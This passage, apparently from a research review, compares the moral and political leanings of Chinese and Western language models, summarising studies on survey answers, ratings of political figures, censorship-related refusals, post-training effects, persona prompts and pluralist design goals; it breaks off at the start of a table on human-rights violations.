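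These results are a good reason to distrust small differences between models, such as the interaction of 0.03 on the World Values Survey. They cast less doubt on the shared lean towards Americans, because random variation would push some models towards Americans and others towards Chinese people, and averaging 20 answers removes much of it. Nguyen and Ahmad found the Western lean in every model they could place on the map, despite the noise.

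Their ratio can also exaggerate the problem. A high ratio means the models are hard to tell apart, but they may still clearly resemble one population more than the other. For example, if all models gave nearly the same answer, the variation between them would be tiny and the ratio high, even if that answer were much closer to Americans' answers than to Chinese people's.

A flaw in the format that affects every model in the same way is a greater threat to the main result, because repeating the question would not remove it. Haslett and colleagues used one basic wording for each survey. But the two surveys had different questions and rating scales, and the lean appeared in both, in English and in Chinese, so a single quirk of wording is an unlikely cause. Khan and colleagues say that their results don't make such surveys fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers publish their plans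 in advance and check whether their findings hold when the method changes.

Even when a model's survey answers are stable, they may be a poor guide to its behaviour. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) describes research by Shen and colleagues in which models' survey answers correlated only weakly with what they did in situations involving those values. This matters because most people ask chatbots for advice or help with writing rather than survey questions such as how they would rate divorce from 1 to 10.

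### Why Chinese models might lean towards American values

Companies rarely publish their training data, so explanations for the shared lean remain speculative. Models may learn it from English text, which makes up about half of the web according to estimates that Haslett and colleagues cite. Developers in both countries need enormous amounts of text, and much of what is available comes from English speakers. The lean is smaller when models answer in Chinese, which fits this explanation.

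But Chinese models' better knowledge of Chinese culture suggests that they have also learned from more Chinese text. If the mix of languages were the main cause, their values should differ more from those of American models. One possible reason they don't is that people who write online in Chinese are younger and more liberal than the population the World Values Survey represents. The 30 students whose choices resembled ChatGPT's fit this idea, but they are a very small sample.

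Nguyen and Ahmad doubt the data explanation for a different reason. They tested AceGPT, a model with additional training on Arabic text, and found no sign that its position had moved towards those of Arab countries. But it refused to answer a question about national pride, so they could only estimate its position by filling in the missing answer. They also asked every question in English, and the Arabic text came after the model's original training. The result is therefore weak evidence about what pretraining on mostly Arabic text would do.

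Shared tuning methods could explain the high ratings for care. Developers commonly tune models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and avoiding harm is close to what the care questions measure. Haslett and colleagues found no difference between Chinese and American models in how much care contributed to the lean, as you would expect if both groups had learned similar rules. Shared tuning doesn't obviously explain the answers about casual sex, unless developers' ideas of harm also reflect liberal values.

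Negru and colleagues found the opposite result but also consider tuning the most likely cause. They think it gives models the values of their developers' country. Neither study tested whether tuning was the cause. Researchers could test this by giving the surveys to the same models before and after tuning. If the models already leaned the same way before tuning, the lean would have to come mainly from pretraining.

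The third explanation is distillation, which can pass on a teacher model's opinions even through answers to mathematics problems. Besides OpenAI's January 2025 allegation against DeepSeek, Haslett and colleagues cite anecdotes of DeepSeek's model identifying itself as GPT-4. The anecdotes are weak evidence, because a model could also learn to call itself GPT-4 from ChatGPT conversations that people posted online.

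The allegations have since broadened. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba made six of the ten Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested, though the accusation doesn't show that those particular models were distilled from American ones.

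Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. These claims are about the models' capabilities and don't show how much distillation affected their values.

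Distillation from American models could explain how Chinese models acquired an American lean without anyone in China choosing it, but not how the lean arose in the American models.

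## Political judgements of Chinese and Western language models

Chinese and American models hardly differed on moral surveys, but they differ clearly on politics, especially about China. Chinese models judge China's critics more harshly, write more favourably about China and refuse more questions about its politics. But the language of the question matters about as much as the developer's country. Some of the differences also come from rules that governments and companies chose, rather than from the text the models were trained on.

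### Describing 3,991 political figures

The broadest comparison is *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026). Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models about 3,991 people of some political relevance, from heads of state to activists and writers. Six of the models came from the United States, four from China, three from Russia, three from Europe, two from Arab countries and one from Israel. The team first posted the study in October 2024, and the published version uses answers from November and December of that year.

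Models give unstable answers when asked directly for their opinions, so the study used two steps. The researchers first asked a model to "tell me about" a person, as an ordinary user might. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the same model its description as something that "someone wrote" and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The model answered on a scale from very negative (0) to very positive (1), in steps of 0.25. Claude, for example, described Edward Snowden, who leaked details of American surveillance, and then rated its own description as neutral.

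Each model rated its own text, so a score reflects both how the model writes and how it interprets tone. The researchers accepted this because a single judge's political leanings would have affected every score.

They repeated the process in up to six languages per model (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), which gave 77 combinations of model and language. After they removed refusals, factual mix-ups and responses about people too obscure in a given language, 257,417 of the 307,307 responses (about 84%) remained.

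To find patterns, the researchers had GPT-4 assign each person labels based on their English Wikipedia summary. The 61 possible labels included support for human rights and criticism of China. They averaged the scores for each label. Some labels get high scores from every model, and some groups of models rate everyone generously, so the researchers subtracted each label's overall average and then each group's. An invented example shows the effect of these subtractions.

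| Invented example | Human rights activists | Heads of government |
|---|---|---|
| American models | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Chinese models | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The average rating is 0.75 for activists and 0.45 for heads of government. After these averages are subtracted, the American models score +0.05 for activists and −0.05 for heads of government, and the Chinese models score the reverse. A chart of these scores would show opposite leanings, although both groups of models rate activists well above heads of government. The subtraction removes any lean that all the models share and isolates the interaction between a model's origin and the kind of politician.

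### Differences by region and language

Western models were relatively favourable towards people associated with human rights, equality, peace and minority groups. They differed most from the models from Arab countries, which were relatively negative about the same people. The Chinese models stood out for being particularly critical of a narrower group, the people whom GPT-4 had labelled as critics of China.

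The language of the prompt had similar effects. In Chinese, models were more favourable towards China's supporters and much less favourable towards its critics. In Russian, they were more critical of the West. Answers in English, French and Spanish closely resembled one another.

Region and language are hard to separate in this study because each regional average includes part of the language effect. Of the six languages tested, three of the four Chinese models and both Arab models officially supported only English and their home language, so half of their model-language combinations were in the home language. Several Western models answered in all six languages.

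One comparison deliberately varied both the developer's country and the language, testing Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English. The American models were much more favourable towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models mostly favoured Chinese, Russian, Soviet and North Korean leaders. The comparison doesn't show how much of this large difference would remain if both groups had answered in the same language.

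### Companies in the same country

Models from the same country can also differ. Among the American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable towards people with progressive views on inclusion, equality and the environment. xAI's Grok was relatively favourable towards people who stood for national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Meta's models were closer to Gemini, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were closer to Grok. Neither the developers' country nor the prompt language can explain these differences, because both were the same for all of these models.

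The four Chinese models also differed from one another. Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable towards people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's ERNIE preferred those associated with economic strategy and central planning. The two were also on opposite sides of the Chinese group in their support for the United States and Europe against China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that this is because Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba wants Qwen to do well internationally. This is plausible, but it is a guess based on one model from each company.

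### Writing about 60 political issues

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) is a smaller study that separates the effect of a prompt's language from that of a model's country of origin more cleanly, because every model answered every prompt in both English and Chinese. The prompts covered 30 issues from American news stories about China and 30 from Chinese news stories about the United States. Each issue appeared in 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or an outline for a report, with three framings and in two languages, for a total of 36,000 prompts per model.

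Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each text as wholly favourable, mostly favourable, neutral, mostly critical, wholly critical, or a refusal. On a sample of 500 texts that people had also labelled, its agreement with their labels was 0.81, where 1 is perfect, and was almost the same in both languages.

The table gives the share of favourable texts minus the share of critical ones, calculated from the study's results.

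| Model | US issues, English | China issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | +11.6 | −22.2 | +19.0 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | +3.1 | −27.8 | +8.0 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −5.5 | −18.0 | −13.6 | +23.2 |
| Qwen3 (China) | −5.8 | −14.3 | −16.1 | +28.2 |

In English, all four models wrote more favourably about the US issues. This shared gap may come from the choice of issues, since those from American news include cyber-espionage and the fentanyl trade, which are hard to write about favourably. But the gap was larger for the American models (32.4 points on average) than for the Chinese ones (10.5), an interaction of 21.9 points.

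In Chinese, the gap reversed. The American models still favoured the US issues, by 12.1 points, while the Chinese models favoured the China issues by 40.6. The interaction was therefore 52.7 points, more than twice as large as in English, so comparing the models only in English would miss most of the difference between them.

Lim and Röttger conclude that language affected the models' stances more than the developer's country did. On a measure of how much two sets of stances differ, where 0 means they are identical, changing the language produced an average difference of 0.0663 and changing the country produced 0.0559. The measure ignores direction, so it counts all four models' greater tendency to take sides in Chinese as an effect of language, even where this favours neither country. Changing the language moved the gap between US and China issues by 35.7 points on average, and changing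 the developer's country moved it by 37.3, so the two effects on that gap are almost equal. With only two models per country, neither comparison reliably shows which effect is larger.

Language mattered most for many of the China issues. On Xi Jinping's approach to governance, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese. The model's origin mattered more for several US issues, including economic policy and American influence in Latin America.

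### Refusals and false answers

Models can also decline to discuss a subject. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually, and events censored on Chinese social media.

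When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

The Chinese models also tended to give more completely inaccurate answers, meaning answers that lacked the key facts. The rate was 8% to 22% for the Chinese models and 6% to 10% for the American ones. Some answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

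Baichuan refused most of the questions, which may be why its inaccuracy rate of 8% looks no worse than the American models'. If the 8% is a share of all its responses, including refusals, about 21% of the answers it gave were completely inaccurate.

Pan and Xu argue that government censorship is an important cause of these differences. Their main evidence comes from 30 questions they judged less sensitive, on topics such as regulations and historical events that people in China can discuss publicly. Chinese models refused these far less often than the rest, and the difference from American models was much smaller. If Chinese models were just less capable, or if their developers had aimed for a different kind of product, the difference should have been about as large on these questions as on the others.

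This is good evidence against a general lack of ability, but weaker evidence against an explanation based on training data, because censorship also removes text about sensitive events from the Chinese web. A model that had never read about Liu Xiaobo might invent a scientist even if no rule required it to. The researchers also treated "I don't know" as a sign of refusal.

State-written text is concentrated in documents about politics. Waight and colleagues found state-coordinated text in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in training data, but in 3.3% to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders and institutions, depending on the leader or institution. Training data could therefore produce a large difference between models on politics and a small one elsewhere, just as a rule would.

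When Pan and Xu asked the questions in English, models refused somewhat less often than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Missing Chinese text is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although a model trained mainly on Chinese text could lack the same facts in either language. Pan and Xu state that their study doesn't establish a causal link with regulation.

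### Rules as a route into a model

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that 611 generative AI services had registered by November 2025.

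The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the rules took effect, and it refused far less often than the other Chinese models. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals. But ChatGLM is a single model from an academic project, and its developers may have had different priorities.

The rules can also change what a model learns by determining which data a company uses, so law and training data are not fully separate explanations. After a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages, and that other companies had improved their filters.

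American developers also shape their models' political behaviour, mostly through company policy. Anthropic has tried to make Claude politically "even-handed" and reported a score of 94% on its own test, according to Fortune (2026). A company can also change its model's behaviour quickly, as xAI did with Grok and Google did with Gemini. Each American company writes its own policy, so their models can diverge more, which may be one reason Gemini and Grok differ. Chinese companies all answer to the same regulator, yet refusal rates among Chinese models released after the rules took effect ranged from 32% to 60%, so a shared law may leave developers some choice.

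### Changing only the country in a request

Comparing refusal rates can't show whether a model protects the Chinese government or is cautious about politics everywhere. To separate the two, in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues gave ten models the same political requests set in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the place was China. General caution can't explain this, because only the place changed.

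Chinese models refused to help organise people more often than they refused to express political opinions, even when the planned action was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. This similarity makes it more likely that the models' refusals follow political priorities rather than a general tendency to avoid controversy.

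The match was imperfect, since the models also refused some plain criticism that posed little risk of collective action. They often deflected questions in Chinese that they would have refused in English, so a study that counts only refusals could underestimate how much they avoid.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also found that the overall difference in political refusals between Chinese and American models depended on which models they included. The rates Pan and Xu measured therefore don't generalize well to Chinese models as a whole. The newer experiment is stronger because it compares each model with itself, but it can't show whether a model learned to treat China differently because of the law, its training data or its developer's choices.

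### Before and after post-training

Some developers release both a base model, which has only been pretrained, and the chat model they made from it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven such pairs, four from Chinese developers and three from Western ones. They described disputes between two countries to the models, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and order, and also asked which had acted less justifiably.

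The score is the logarithm of the odds that a model chooses China:

score = log(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

A score of 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The table gives the results for the Chinese models in English.

| Model | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
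| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China during post-training. All three Western models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) moved away from it, by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent conclude that the bias originates in post-training, not in pretraining data.

The evidence for a general pattern is weaker than this suggests. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would happen 12.5% of the time. A test that also uses the size of each change gives a probability of about 3%. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84 when it had to explain its reasoning before answering. The lower score still means odds of more than 2 to 1 for China, although Qwen's final choices were split almost evenly.

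A base model trained largely on Chinese text showed no clear preference for China, which counts against the idea that a country's text automatically makes a model loyal to that country. However, the models were small, and the disputes did not include Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tiananmen, where any effect of Chinese rules should be largest. A base model could also have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out.

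Post-training a model to be helpful or harmless might also change its attitudes to countries as a side effect, so the study can't show whether a change came from deliberate political training.

The result also doesn't rule out an effect of pretraining. When Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 extra pretraining on Chinese news, state-scripted articles had a stronger effect than other articles on the same topics and dates. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on the other articles called it a hybrid, while the one trained on scripted articles answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

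Newer models can still be influenced in this way. Waight and colleagues replicated the results of three of their six studies, including the comparison of Chinese and English prompts, on the newest models available when the paper came out in July 2026. This influence may matter more in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

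### Why moral surveys gave a different answer

On the World Values Survey, the shared lean was ten times as large as the interaction with the developer's country. In Lim and Röttger's English results, the two were about equal, with a shared lean (the average gap between US and China issues) of 21.4 points and an interaction of 21.9. In Chinese, the interaction was nearly four times as large as the average gap. The average gap depends on which issues the researchers chose, but the contrast with the moral surveys is too large for that choice alone to explain.

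The main reason is probably the subject matter. China's rules are specific about subversion, national unity and the country's image, but much less so about divorce or casual sex. A developer can comply by changing how a model handles a narrow set of topics, without changing its judgements on everyday morals. The survey comparison also left out questions about political regimes, where the Chinese models would have been most likely to differ.

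The methods also differ. The moral surveys compared models with people, which can reveal a lean that every model has. Buyl and colleagues' study of political figures compared models with one another and subtracted whatever they shared. If Chinese and American models all had liberal views on homosexuality, only the moral surveys would detect it. A Chinese model can therefore answer most moral questions like an American and still rate China's critics unusually harshly.

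### Whether models reflect their creators' ideology

Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's political stance reflects the worldview of its creators, although they didn't try to identify the causes. "Creators" could mean the engineers who built a model, the managers who set its policies or the government that regulates the company. The researchers in these studies didn't ask developers about their own politics. An engineer at Baidu may privately disagree with what ERNIE writes about a dissident, but the company would still have to follow the law.

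The evidence supports the view that a model's political answers depend on where it was made and by which company. Given the experiment that changed only the country in a request, some form of political restriction is the most likely explanation for how Chinese models respond on Chinese politics. Company policy is a reasonable guess at why Gemini and Grok differ, but differences in training data could also be the cause.

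A restriction of this kind is deliberate, unlike the other-race effect, which arises because people best recognise the kinds of faces they have seen most. Chinese models do better than American ones on questions about China's history and literature, yet they refuse more questions about its politics and tend to get more of them wrong. A general lack of exposure to China can't explain that, though a shortage of uncensored text about particular events could explain some of the errors.

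A government decides what its state media print, but a model learns from those articles as it does from any other text. American models can therefore learn to describe China's government more favourably in Chinese, even though their developers never chose this and Chinese law doesn't require it of them.

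## Changing a model's vantage point, and deciding what to aim for

A developer can try to change a language model's vantage point during pretraining, during later tuning or through the prompt. All three can shift a model's answers, but none reliably makes them match the views of a particular society. It is also unclear whether the answers should match those views. A face recognition system that confuses two people has made a mistake, but if a model used in China answers a moral survey as an American would, its answers may not be wrong, even though most people there would disagree with them.

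### Models built for one country

Companies and governments in several countries are building their own language models, partly in the hope that these will reflect local culture. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six models built for India with six global ones. They used 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans gave clearly different answers, and measured each model's lean:

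lean = (similarity to Indians − similarity to Americans) / (1 − similarity between Indians and Americans)

A lean of +1 is fully Indian and −1 is fully American. Suppose the two countries' answers have a similarity of 0.6, and a model's answers have a similarity of 0.7 to the Indian answers and 0.8 to the American ones. The model's lean is (0.7 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.6) = −0.25.

When asked in English without a persona, none of the Indian models leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, the largest, leaned further towards the United States (−0.22) than the French model it was made from. When asked about military rule, 53% of Indians called it a somewhat or very good way to govern. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, although only 63% of Americans chose that answer.

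Training for India did not reliably add knowledge of the country either. The table shows accuracy on 46 questions about Indian customs for four of the Indian models and the global models they were made from.

| Indian model | Made from | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gajendra | Llama 2 | 57% | 45% |
| Airavata | Llama 2 | 57% | 52% |
| Aryabhatta | Gemma | 50% | 53% |
| Sarvam-M | Mistral 3.1 | 81% | 79% |

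Each question counts for about two percentage points, so the changes for Aryabhatta and Sarvam-M are tiny. But on 29 questions about Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M's accuracy fell from 61% to 35%, barely better than guessing.

The researchers also asked 115 Indians to write short texts, most of them with suggestions from either Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. When people wrote about their favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs.

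These results are weak evidence about pretraining, because developers made most of the Indian models by training a Western model further, often on little text or on text machine-translated from English. A model pretrained mainly on text by Indians might do better.

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) finds that training a model mainly on a country's own text does not guarantee that it will understand the culture better. But two models with no Korean training did distinctly badly on Korean material, so local text seems necessary but not sufficient.

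### Tuning on people's preferences

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then apply preference tuning. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after these stages, using 245 opinion questions that people in seven countries had answered. The table shows how much closer Llama 2's answers were to Americans' answers than to those of people in three other countries.

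| Compared with | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | +0.3 points | +4.5 points |
| China | +1.4 points | +3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | +3.5 points |

The other models changed in the same direction. Tuning did not significantly affect how they compared with Germany or Australia, so it seems to have moved them towards Western opinion in general.

Tuning also helped speakers of some kinds of English more than others. In one test, models read transcripts of a guessing game and had to name the secret word. Supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of one version of Mistral by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17.1. Preference tuning changed the results much less.

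*Value Drifts* (2025) offers an explanation for the small effect of preference tuning. In widely used datasets, the preferred and rejected answers express similar values, so training on them teaches a model little about values. When the researchers created pairs of answers that expressed clearly different values, preference tuning could override what the model had learned in supervised fine-tuning.

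Recruiting raters from more countries may achieve little if all the answers they compare come from the same vantage point. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular answer. If the model offers only secular answers, raters who want a religious one can't express that preference.

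Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday requests, three of them selected to represent different values. The researchers placed people's choices and the answers of 21 models on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. Only 41% of people fell within the range of the models' English answers. The rest were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any of the models.

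That figure may exaggerate the mismatch. The main analysis left out every case where a participant preferred the fourth response, which was an ordinary answer from Llama. In addition, GPT-4o classified the models' answers and sometimes made mistakes.

To fix this, the researchers asked one model for four responses at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. Models trained on these sets to favour a particular value beat their original versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, compared with close to 50% for models trained on ordinary sets. GPT-4o chose both the preferred answers for training and the winners, so the experiment shows that models can learn different values but doesn't show whether people like the results. The researchers have since used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in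 the same five countries.

Small additions to the tuning data can also matter. Ryan and colleagues found that about 13% of the examples used to tune one supposedly English model were in other languages, and that its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages they tested.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Prompting is much cheaper than training. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, later updated to include GPT-4o), Tao, Viberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to answer as an average person from each of 107 countries and territories. On the Inglehart-Welzel map, these prompts reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the local population's from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, it fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

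But the prompts did not help for 29% of places. GPT-4o's ordinary answers were very close to Finland's (a distance of 0.20), and asking it to answer as a Finn increased the distance to 2.43. For Taiwan, the distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

Newer models have similar problems. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested eight models on Hofstede's survey, using prompts aimed at six countries. Seven moved closer to the intended countries overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance fell by about 24%, while Llama 3.1 moved further away for five of the six countries.

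Prompts for France were the least successful. All eight models still gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of France. When GPT-5 answered as a French person, its answers were at a distance of 159 from France and 75 from the United States. The models may have treated "French" as little more than "Western".

The wording of the prompt matters too. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They measured the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each model's answer and the answers of people in a country. The table shows how much three kinds of prompt reduced that gap, compared with asking in English without naming a country.

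| Model | "I am from Egypt" | "Answer as if you are from Egypt" | "How would someone from Egypt answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, but it reduced GPT-5.4's gap by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because a single answer can't match a population whose members disagree. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, the best single answer still leaves a gap of 0.4.

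The prompts helped most with religion and least with trust in institutions and democracy. GPT-5.4, for example, missed China's unusually high trust in institutions. The models seem to have learned the most familiar differences between countries but not the less obvious ones. Personas also had only a weak effect on the Chinese and American models that Haslett and colleagues tested.

Regional models had no clear advantage at prediction. On questions for three Arab countries, the Arabic model Jais moved away from people's real answers by 0.022, while GPT-5.4 moved towards them by 0.114. However, Jais is a small model, which may explain the difference.

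A prompt can also replace a Western answer with a stereotype. When Agarwal and colleagues told Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian, all of its first suggestions became Indian. But it described them in phrases such as "spices that tell a story", which sound more like tourist advertising than the way people write about everyday food.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, found a similar problem when they compared models' role-played answers with those of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The models' personas varied less than real people did. The personas' answers were also usually closer to what people thought their community believed than to what they believed themselves. A persona prompt may therefore reproduce what people think a culture believes more readily than its members' own opinions.

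### Whether training can come too late

Contact with people of another race seems to reduce the other-race effect far more during primary school than in adulthood. If models had a similar critical period, developers would have to get pretraining right, because later training could only make small corrections.

Liu and colleagues tested how easily later training can remove a political lean. They started with eleven versions of Llama 3.1 whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced dataset brought every version back to an even split.

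Other methods were less effective. Training the models on a balanced set of pairs of preferred and rejected answers left them close to where they had started. Strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of examples from the other side. In some training sequences that rewarded a model's own answers, no mixture of examples restored an even split, probably because a model that always gives the same answer rarely produces an alternative to reward.

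Earlier training could also affect how hard a model's final position was to change. The researchers took models that leaned Republican after two stages of training and tried to change their answers without retraining them. With one method, models that had leaned Republican from the start changed 2% of their answers, while those that had started neutral changed 10%.

This looks a little like the lasting effect of childhood experience, but both stages came after pretraining. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) tests the analogy more directly. For Japanese, continuing to pretrain an existing model was about as cost-efficient as starting from scratch, even for improving cultural understanding. If early training on mostly English text had permanently limited what the models could learn, starting from scratch should have been clearly better.

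The Indian models may have failed because their training was too limited or too dependent on translation, so their failures don't show that it came too late. A fair test would give two copies of a model the same text, one early in pretraining and the other late. Until researchers find a difference this way, the critical period is only a suggestive analogy.

### Errors and disagreements

The question of whether two photographs show the same person has a right answer, so a system that gets it wrong more often for East Asian faces than for white ones has a defect. Nobody could reasonably defend the extra mistakes as the system's cultural perspective. Developers can check whether a remedy such as balanced training data has reduced the difference in error rates.

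Moral surveys are different because they record disagreement. Even if moral questions have right answers, as many philosophers believe, a survey measures how many people hold a view, not whether it is correct. A developer who moves a model's views on divorce towards those of Chinese respondents is therefore choosing which views to favour rather than correcting a measurement.

Questions about what people think, however, do have right answers. If a model predicts that most Egyptians consider religion unimportant, the prediction is wrong, whatever view of religion the model should express. A model can therefore become more accurate about a society's values without adopting them.

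Etiquette is also partly a matter of fact. In India, passing someone the salt with your left hand can be disrespectful because people there treat it that way. A model's answer that this is acceptable is bad advice for a visitor, even one who thinks the custom is arbitrary.

Picture description falls between the two kinds of case. A caption that mentions a dog when there is no dog is wrong in any language. But an accurate caption for a picture of zebras in a field can begin with either the zebras or the field. What a caption should include depends on the reader's purpose and on what people expect of a description in their language. If Japanese users expect more detail than a captioning service provides, they have a reasonable complaint, even if its captions are accurate.

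The same distinction applies to politics. Describing Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist is a factual error, but people who know the facts of his life can still disagree about whether to admire what he did.

### Matching the user's society

Developers could aim for a model to reflect the values of the society its user lives in. Yao and colleagues argue that individual preferences can't settle questions that depend on shared expectations, such as what adult children owe their parents. They also found that a small random sample of a country's people represented its values better than a full sample from another country did.

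The main objection is that national averages hide minorities. On a survey of basic values, the average difference between demographic groups within the same country was 0.306, nearly as large as the 0.354 between countries. Small groups vary more by chance, but these groups also differed from their country's full sample more than random samples did. Zhang and colleagues also found a wide range of preferences within each of the five countries they surveyed.

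A developer could reply that an average is only a starting point, which users can change by saying more about themselves. This is better than giving everyone an American default. But people who differ from the majority still have to correct the model's assumptions, and some of them may not want to tell a company about their religion or sexuality.

It is also hard to know what a society's values imply in a particular case. Yao and colleagues used people's answers to a general survey to predict which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the subject. People gave more weight to conformity than to independence on questions of law and rights, but favored independence when choosing how to live their own lives.

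For some questions, the necessary data don't exist. The World Values Survey has no Chinese answers about political regimes, so a developer trying to match Chinese opinion on that subject might end up matching what the government permits.

### Representing the spread of views

Another aim is pluralism, which means making room for several views instead of choosing one. Agarwal and colleagues describe three versions that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024. Suppose 60% of a country's people think adult children should live near their ageing parents and 40% disagree.

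- Under Overton pluralism, named after the range of opinions that are acceptable in public debate, each answer would present both views.
- Under steerable pluralism, the model would argue from whichever view the user asked for.
- Under distributional pluralism, the model would support the first view in about 60% of conversations and the second in about 40%.

Distributional pluralism makes sense for simulating a survey, but it is an odd way to give advice because chance would decide which view each user received. It is also hard to achieve, because training often exaggerates the majority's share.

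Presenting both sides works well for a question about where to live, but much less well for one about abuse. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) cites a survey question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. In New Zealand, 91% of respondents said never, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A model that reproduced the Tajik distribution would treat wife-beating as at least sometimes justified in about three quarters of its answers. A model that always presented both sides would make the question seem like an ordinary difference of opinion.

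Pluralists can reply that describing a view is different from recommending it. A researcher studying attitudes in Tajikistan needs to know how common this view is, but a model shouldn't offer it as an option to a man asking how to treat his wife. Pluralists can also limit a model's advice to reasonable views. But then somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and they can't do that by counting how many people hold each one.

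### Holding to common standards

Human rights are an obvious candidate for such a standard. Zhou and colleagues gave World Values Survey questions to five older models and used three language models to judge whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or charters from South-East Asia, the Arab world and Africa. The table shows the share of each model's answers that the judges labelled as violations.

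| Model | Universal Declaration | South-East Asian | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
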